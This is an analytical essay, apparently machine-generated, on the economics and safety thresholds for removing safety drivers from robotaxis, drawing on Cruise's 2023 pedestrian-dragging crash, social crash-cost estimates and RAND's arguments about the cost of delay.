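Part of the harm also falls on people who never agreed to the risk. A passenger can look up the company's record and take the bus instead, but a pedestrian has no such choice and gets none of the savings. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so their lack of consent alone supports requiring that driverless cars add nothing to the danger people already face, but not that they pose no danger at all.

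The last premise is that money can fix a shortage of assistants but can't undo a serious injury. A company with too few assistants can hire more next month, and most of the people affected will have lost only some time. If someone's leg is crushed, the company can only compensate them. Society does accept some injuries in return for mobility, so this premise doesn't rule out accepting any risk of injury, but it is a reason to gather the evidence before the driver leaves.

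In 2023, Templeton defended Cruise's frequent requests for help by distinguishing them from safety problems. By the same reasoning, infrequent requests don't show that a car is safe. Some requests do bear on safety, though, because a wrong answer could hurt someone, as with the one about the school bus in Austin.

### What the operator's own costs would recommend

In the worked case, a driver costs $2.50 a mile and remote assistance 12.5 cents, so removing the driver saves about $2.40 a mile. Suppose the fleet would have no police-reportable crashes with a driver and one every 50,000 miles without, and that each crash costs the operator an average of $50,000 in repairs, claims and lost business. Crashes would then cost $1 a mile, and the company would still save about $1.40 a mile by removing the driver.

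One crash per 50,000 miles is about six times the national rate for human-driven vehicles, which each crash once every 301,000 miles. It is ten times the popular figure of one per 500,000 miles, which counts crashes rather than the vehicles in them. At one crash per 50,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have 80 crashes. Those crashes would cost $4 million, but removing the drivers would save $9.6 million. Removing them would lose money only if the cars crashed more than once every 21,000 miles, about 14 times as often as human-driven vehicles do.

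A sensible board would also allow for the chance that the company loses its licence because of a bad crash. But the board would have to estimate that chance itself, and a company eager to launch has a strong incentive to underestimate it.

### Adding the costs that other people bear

An economist would reply that the calculation is wrong because it leaves out most of the harm. If the operator had to pay the full value of every injury and death, it would have a financial reason to keep the driver for longer.

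NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* counts 36,500 people killed, 4.5 million injured and 23 million vehicles damaged that year. The $340 billion covers economic losses such as medical care, lost work, property damage and congestion. With lost quality of life included, the total is nearly $1.4 trillion. If crashes involved as many vehicles on average as they did in 2024, those 23 million vehicles were in about 13 million crashes, and the average crash cost about $26,000 in economic losses, or $108,000 with lost quality of life included.

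Those averages include many minor crashes that nobody reported. Police-reported crashes make up a little under half of the total. If they accounted for all the harm, each would have cost about $230,000 on average in 2019 prices, so their true average cost in those prices must be lower.

| Costs counted | Cost per crash | Removing the driver stops paying at one crash per | Multiple of the human rate |
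| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's own, assumed | $50,000 | 21,000 miles | 14 |
| Society's, averaged over all crashes | $108,000 | 45,000 miles | 3 |
| Society's, all assigned to police-reported crashes | $230,000 | 96,000 miles | 3 |

The middle row uses the human rate that includes unreported crashes, one per 141,000 miles, and the other two use the police-reported rate.

The economist is right that social costs change the answer. At $230,000 a crash, one crash per 50,000 miles costs $4.60 a mile, far more than the driver's wages. But even with all social costs counted, removing the driver would make economic sense at up to three times the human crash rate, or about four times if the alternative were an ordinary taxi, whose driver also crashes. The limit is this high because a driver at $30 an hour costs much more per mile than the average harm done by driving.

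The answer also depends on what the driver earns. If drivers and remote staff earned $10 an hour instead of $30, removing the driver would save only about 80 cents a mile, and the last row would change to one crash per 290,000 miles, close to the human rate. Under this calculation, pedestrians therefore get less protection where drivers are better paid. Economists usually place a higher value on lives in richer countries, which would offset some of the difference between countries, but not between well-paid and badly paid drivers in the same city.

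Making operators pay for the harm they cause is still a good idea. Roads & Bridges' *The NHTSA's New Report Says Traffic Crashes Cost Drivers $340 Billion* reports that people not directly involved in crashes bear about three-quarters of the economic cost, through insurance premiums, taxes and delays. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, describes insurance minimums that reflect the true cost of injury as a well-known policy that is hard to impose on ordinary motorists. It argues that governments could more easily impose such rules on a few fleet owners, if they act before the industry becomes entrenched. Full liability would give a company a reason to keep improving after it has met the safety threshold.

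Liability can't replace the safety threshold. It works through payments made after people are hurt, and a company can close before it has paid them all. It also lets savings for the company and its riders offset injuries to people outside the car.

The remaining argument is about who may weigh safety against cost. A government can reasonably consider costs when it sets the threshold, as it does when it sets a speed limit. But a company that hasn't met the threshold can't use the wages it would save to justify removing the driver, just as a delivery firm can't break the speed limit to save on wages.

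### Cruise's crash in October 2023

In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the company's remote assistance was cheap enough. By then, Cruise had lost its California driverless permits after one of its empty cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the moment the car hit her.

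| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane against the signal, and the car speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, to pull over |
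| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 8.8 | The car stops again, having dragged her 20 feet |

The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. It sent a request for remote help, but the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for an answer. That was too fast for any remote worker to keep it still, however many Cruise employed.

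Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck" a pedestrian. Koopman disagrees, because the technical report found that the car had just enough room to stop if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. Stopping in time would have required an instant reaction, so the better criticism is that the car had been speeding up towards her while she was on a crossing, which left it less time to react.

The case for a safety driver is strongest after the first stop. According to the technical report, an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman thinks a driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. This seems right, because the driver would already have been braking, and the car took seven seconds to drag the pedestrian 20 feet.

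Cruise then made its position much worse by not mentioning the dragging in most of its meetings with officials the next day. More than 100 employees knew about it by that morning, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator. Staff played or tried to play the full video to officials, often over a poor connection. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", though it did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators.

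Cruise stopped driving nationwide, recalled 950 cars and cut its workforce by 24%. Vogt resigned. A year later, Fortune (2024) reported that some Cruise cars in Houston had an empty driver's seat and a safety monitor in the passenger seat who could stop the car. General Motors, Cruise's parent company, called this "limited driverless testing", although the monitor was there to prevent a crash.

### What one crash can and cannot show

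The Cruise crash is only one example, but it is enough to show that a company can be satisfied with its remote assistance costs while its cars still have a dangerous fault. It also shows that extra remote staff can't help when a fault causes harm before they can respond.

The Cruise injury doesn't show that the company's rate of critical incidents was too high. Quinn Emanuel says it was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. At the rate implied by Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have injured about 1.7 pedestrians over that distance, so Cruise looked no worse than average on this measure. One injury is far too few to establish a rate, but a reviewer who looked only at pedestrian injuries might well have let the cars stay on the road. Koopman's objection to relying on averages is a stronger argument against Cruise's car, because no competent driver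 would have set off again without checking.

It is also hard to tell from this case how much of the DMV's response was due to the crash and how much to the way Cruise handled it. Koopman himself thinks the DMV acted mainly because it felt deceived. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting and taken its cars off the road, it might have kept its permits or recovered them within months.

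Koopman also infers that Cruise removed its safety drivers for business and publicity reasons. He points to earlier warnings, including many cases of cars obstructing emergency crews and a collision with a fire engine in August 2023. These incidents are good evidence that the cars weren't ready for the city's streets, but they don't show why managers removed the drivers. The lawyers' report did not examine Cruise's safety processes. GM had told investors that safety would "continue to be the gating metric" for Cruise's expansion, so the stated policy put the safety threshold before the economic one.

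Cruise's settlement with the injured woman, reportedly between $8 million and $12 million, is a useful check on the economist's reply. Spread over five million miles, it comes to $1.60 to $2.40 a mile, roughly what removing the driver saves in the worked case. So even a payment this large might not have made early removal unprofitable. Losing its permits did make early removal unprofitable for Cruise, and that penalty depended largely on how the company treated its regulators.

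### The lives that waiting might cost

The most serious argument against a strict safety threshold is that delay also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) used a RAND model to compare allowing automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions tested, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* says early introduction could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

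This is a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but it doesn't reverse the order of the thresholds. The early policy still requires cars to be safer than human drivers before they go on sale. For police-reported crashes, being 10% better than the average driver means one crash per 334,000 miles, nearly seven times the distance at which removing the driver would already save the operator money. Kalra and Groves disagree with cautious regulators about how high the safety threshold should be, but their comparison doesn't justify a company missing it to save money.

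A threshold of 10% better than human drivers is hard to verify. By Kalra and Paddock's method for road tests, a fleet with a death rate 10% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 22 billion miles to have an even chance of showing it. Showing the same improvement in police-reported crashes would take about 73 million miles. A company that believes its cars are 10% better than human drivers before it removes the driver could easily have cars that are 10% worse. Aiming for a larger improvement protects the public against that mistake.

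The number of lives lost to a delay depends on what is delayed. Ten test cars drive about half a million miles a year, so even if they were much safer than human drivers, keeping the drivers in for another 30 weeks would lead to almost no extra deaths. It would cost the company about $720,000. A fleet the size of Waymo's drives about 208 million miles a year. Average American drivers would be involved in two or three deaths over that distance, so a 10% improvement would save a life about every four years. The enormous totals come from automated cars replacing most driving and continuing to improve for decades. If 30 more weeks of testing delayed that whole future by 30 weeks, the number of lives lost would be very large, since automated cars that did all the driving and were 90% safer would prevent about 35,000 deaths a year at today's numbers.

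The delay probably wouldn't carry over so completely. Cars with safety drivers can still gather experience, and other companies can continue if one has to wait. An early failure can also cause a long delay, as it did at Cruise. But the risk Kalra and Groves describe is real, and a regulator who keeps raising the threshold after cars have met it should have to justify the deaths that may result.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier presents two opposing arguments about expanding driverless cars rapidly. A neurosurgeon who favors it compares the cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. A writer who co-wrote a book on automated driving replies that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

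The co-author's comparison is weak on numbers, because patients die in many trials and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. It is stronger on consent and supervision. Patients agree to join a trial, and outsiders normally watch the results and can stop it, while pedestrians are exposed to a road test without having agreed to it. The surgeon's argument depends on existing results, so it supports letting a fleet with a strong driverless record grow faster but doesn't justify a new company removing its first driver early.

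### Buying safety with caution

The two thresholds are separate tests, but the same software setting can affect both. Engineers choose the level of uncertainty at which the car slows down, stops and requests help. A more cautious car requests help more often, which costs money, but it drives into fewer situations that it has misjudged.

The table shows an invented fleet of 100 cars at three settings. Help costs the same as in the worked case, including delays and one $100 recovery per 1,000 requests, and there are enough staff to keep waits short. At the first setting, the car was unsure before six of every eight critical incidents and detected no problem before the other two. Each time requests double, the number of incidents in which the car was unsure halves.

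| Miles between requests | Cost of help per mile | Critical incidents per million miles, car unsure | Critical incidents per million miles, car unaware | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 18 cents | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 30 cents | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 56 cents | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The worked case allows one critical incident per 200,000 miles, or five per million. The first setting exceeds that limit and the second just meets it. Moving from the first to the second costs about $127,000 per million miles and prevents three critical incidents. If one in five of those would have ended in a crash, that is about $210,000 for each crash prevented. The safety threshold requires this spending, even though it would not make financial sense for an operator that loses $50,000 per crash, and is justified by a crash's cost to society only at the highest estimate.

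Suppose the company has a margin of 25 cents a mile before paying for help. It can afford the first setting, which is too dangerous, but not the second. A setting in between might be affordable but would still be too dangerous, so no setting meets both thresholds. The company has to keep the driver until it has better software or cheaper help. With a margin of 40 cents a mile, it could use the second setting and remove the driver.

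Each further step prevents fewer crashes per dollar. Going from the second setting to the third costs about $850,000 per crash prevented, because the incidents that were easiest to prevent are already gone. More requests also mean more wrong answers from remote staff. If those answers caused 0.5 critical incidents per million miles at the first setting, doubling the requests would add another 0.5 and push the second setting back over the limit.

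A robotaxi's caution also burdens other people. A car that stops more often blocks more traffic. Goswami (2026), in *Safety metrics and autonomous vehicle deployment*, reports that in a quarter of the incidents in Austin's public database, robotaxis had blocked traffic or ignored police directions. He also describes robotaxis calling 911 about unresponsive passengers, who often turn out to be asleep or drunk. The city has to treat each call as a possible cardiac arrest and may send several ambulances and a fire engine. Goswami suggests learning from the home-alarm industry, which passes the cost of false alarms on to customers. Charging the operator would include that expense in the economic threshold, where it belongs, but if a false alarm delays an ambulance for someone else, that is a safety problem.

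None of this extra caution reduces the two incidents per million miles in which the car fails to detect the problem. The setting relies on the system's measure of its uncertainty, which may be low when the system has failed to recognise the man with the mattress. If all eight incidents had been of this kind, the company could have tripled its spending on help and still had eight. Koopman calls overconfidence in unfamiliar situations the central weakness of machine learning, and his examples include robotaxis that drove into freshly poured concrete. Only better detection or a person watching the road helps with incidents the car fails to detect.

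A fixed rule can cover some of the gap, because it doesn't depend on the car recognizing its own uncertainty. Cruise's car did not detect that a woman was underneath it, but it did detect that it had hit something. Koopman recommends that after such a collision, the car wait for a person's approval before moving. At the worked case's prices, a two-minute wait would cost the operator about $3. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over at once because the city had complained so much about cars blocking the road.
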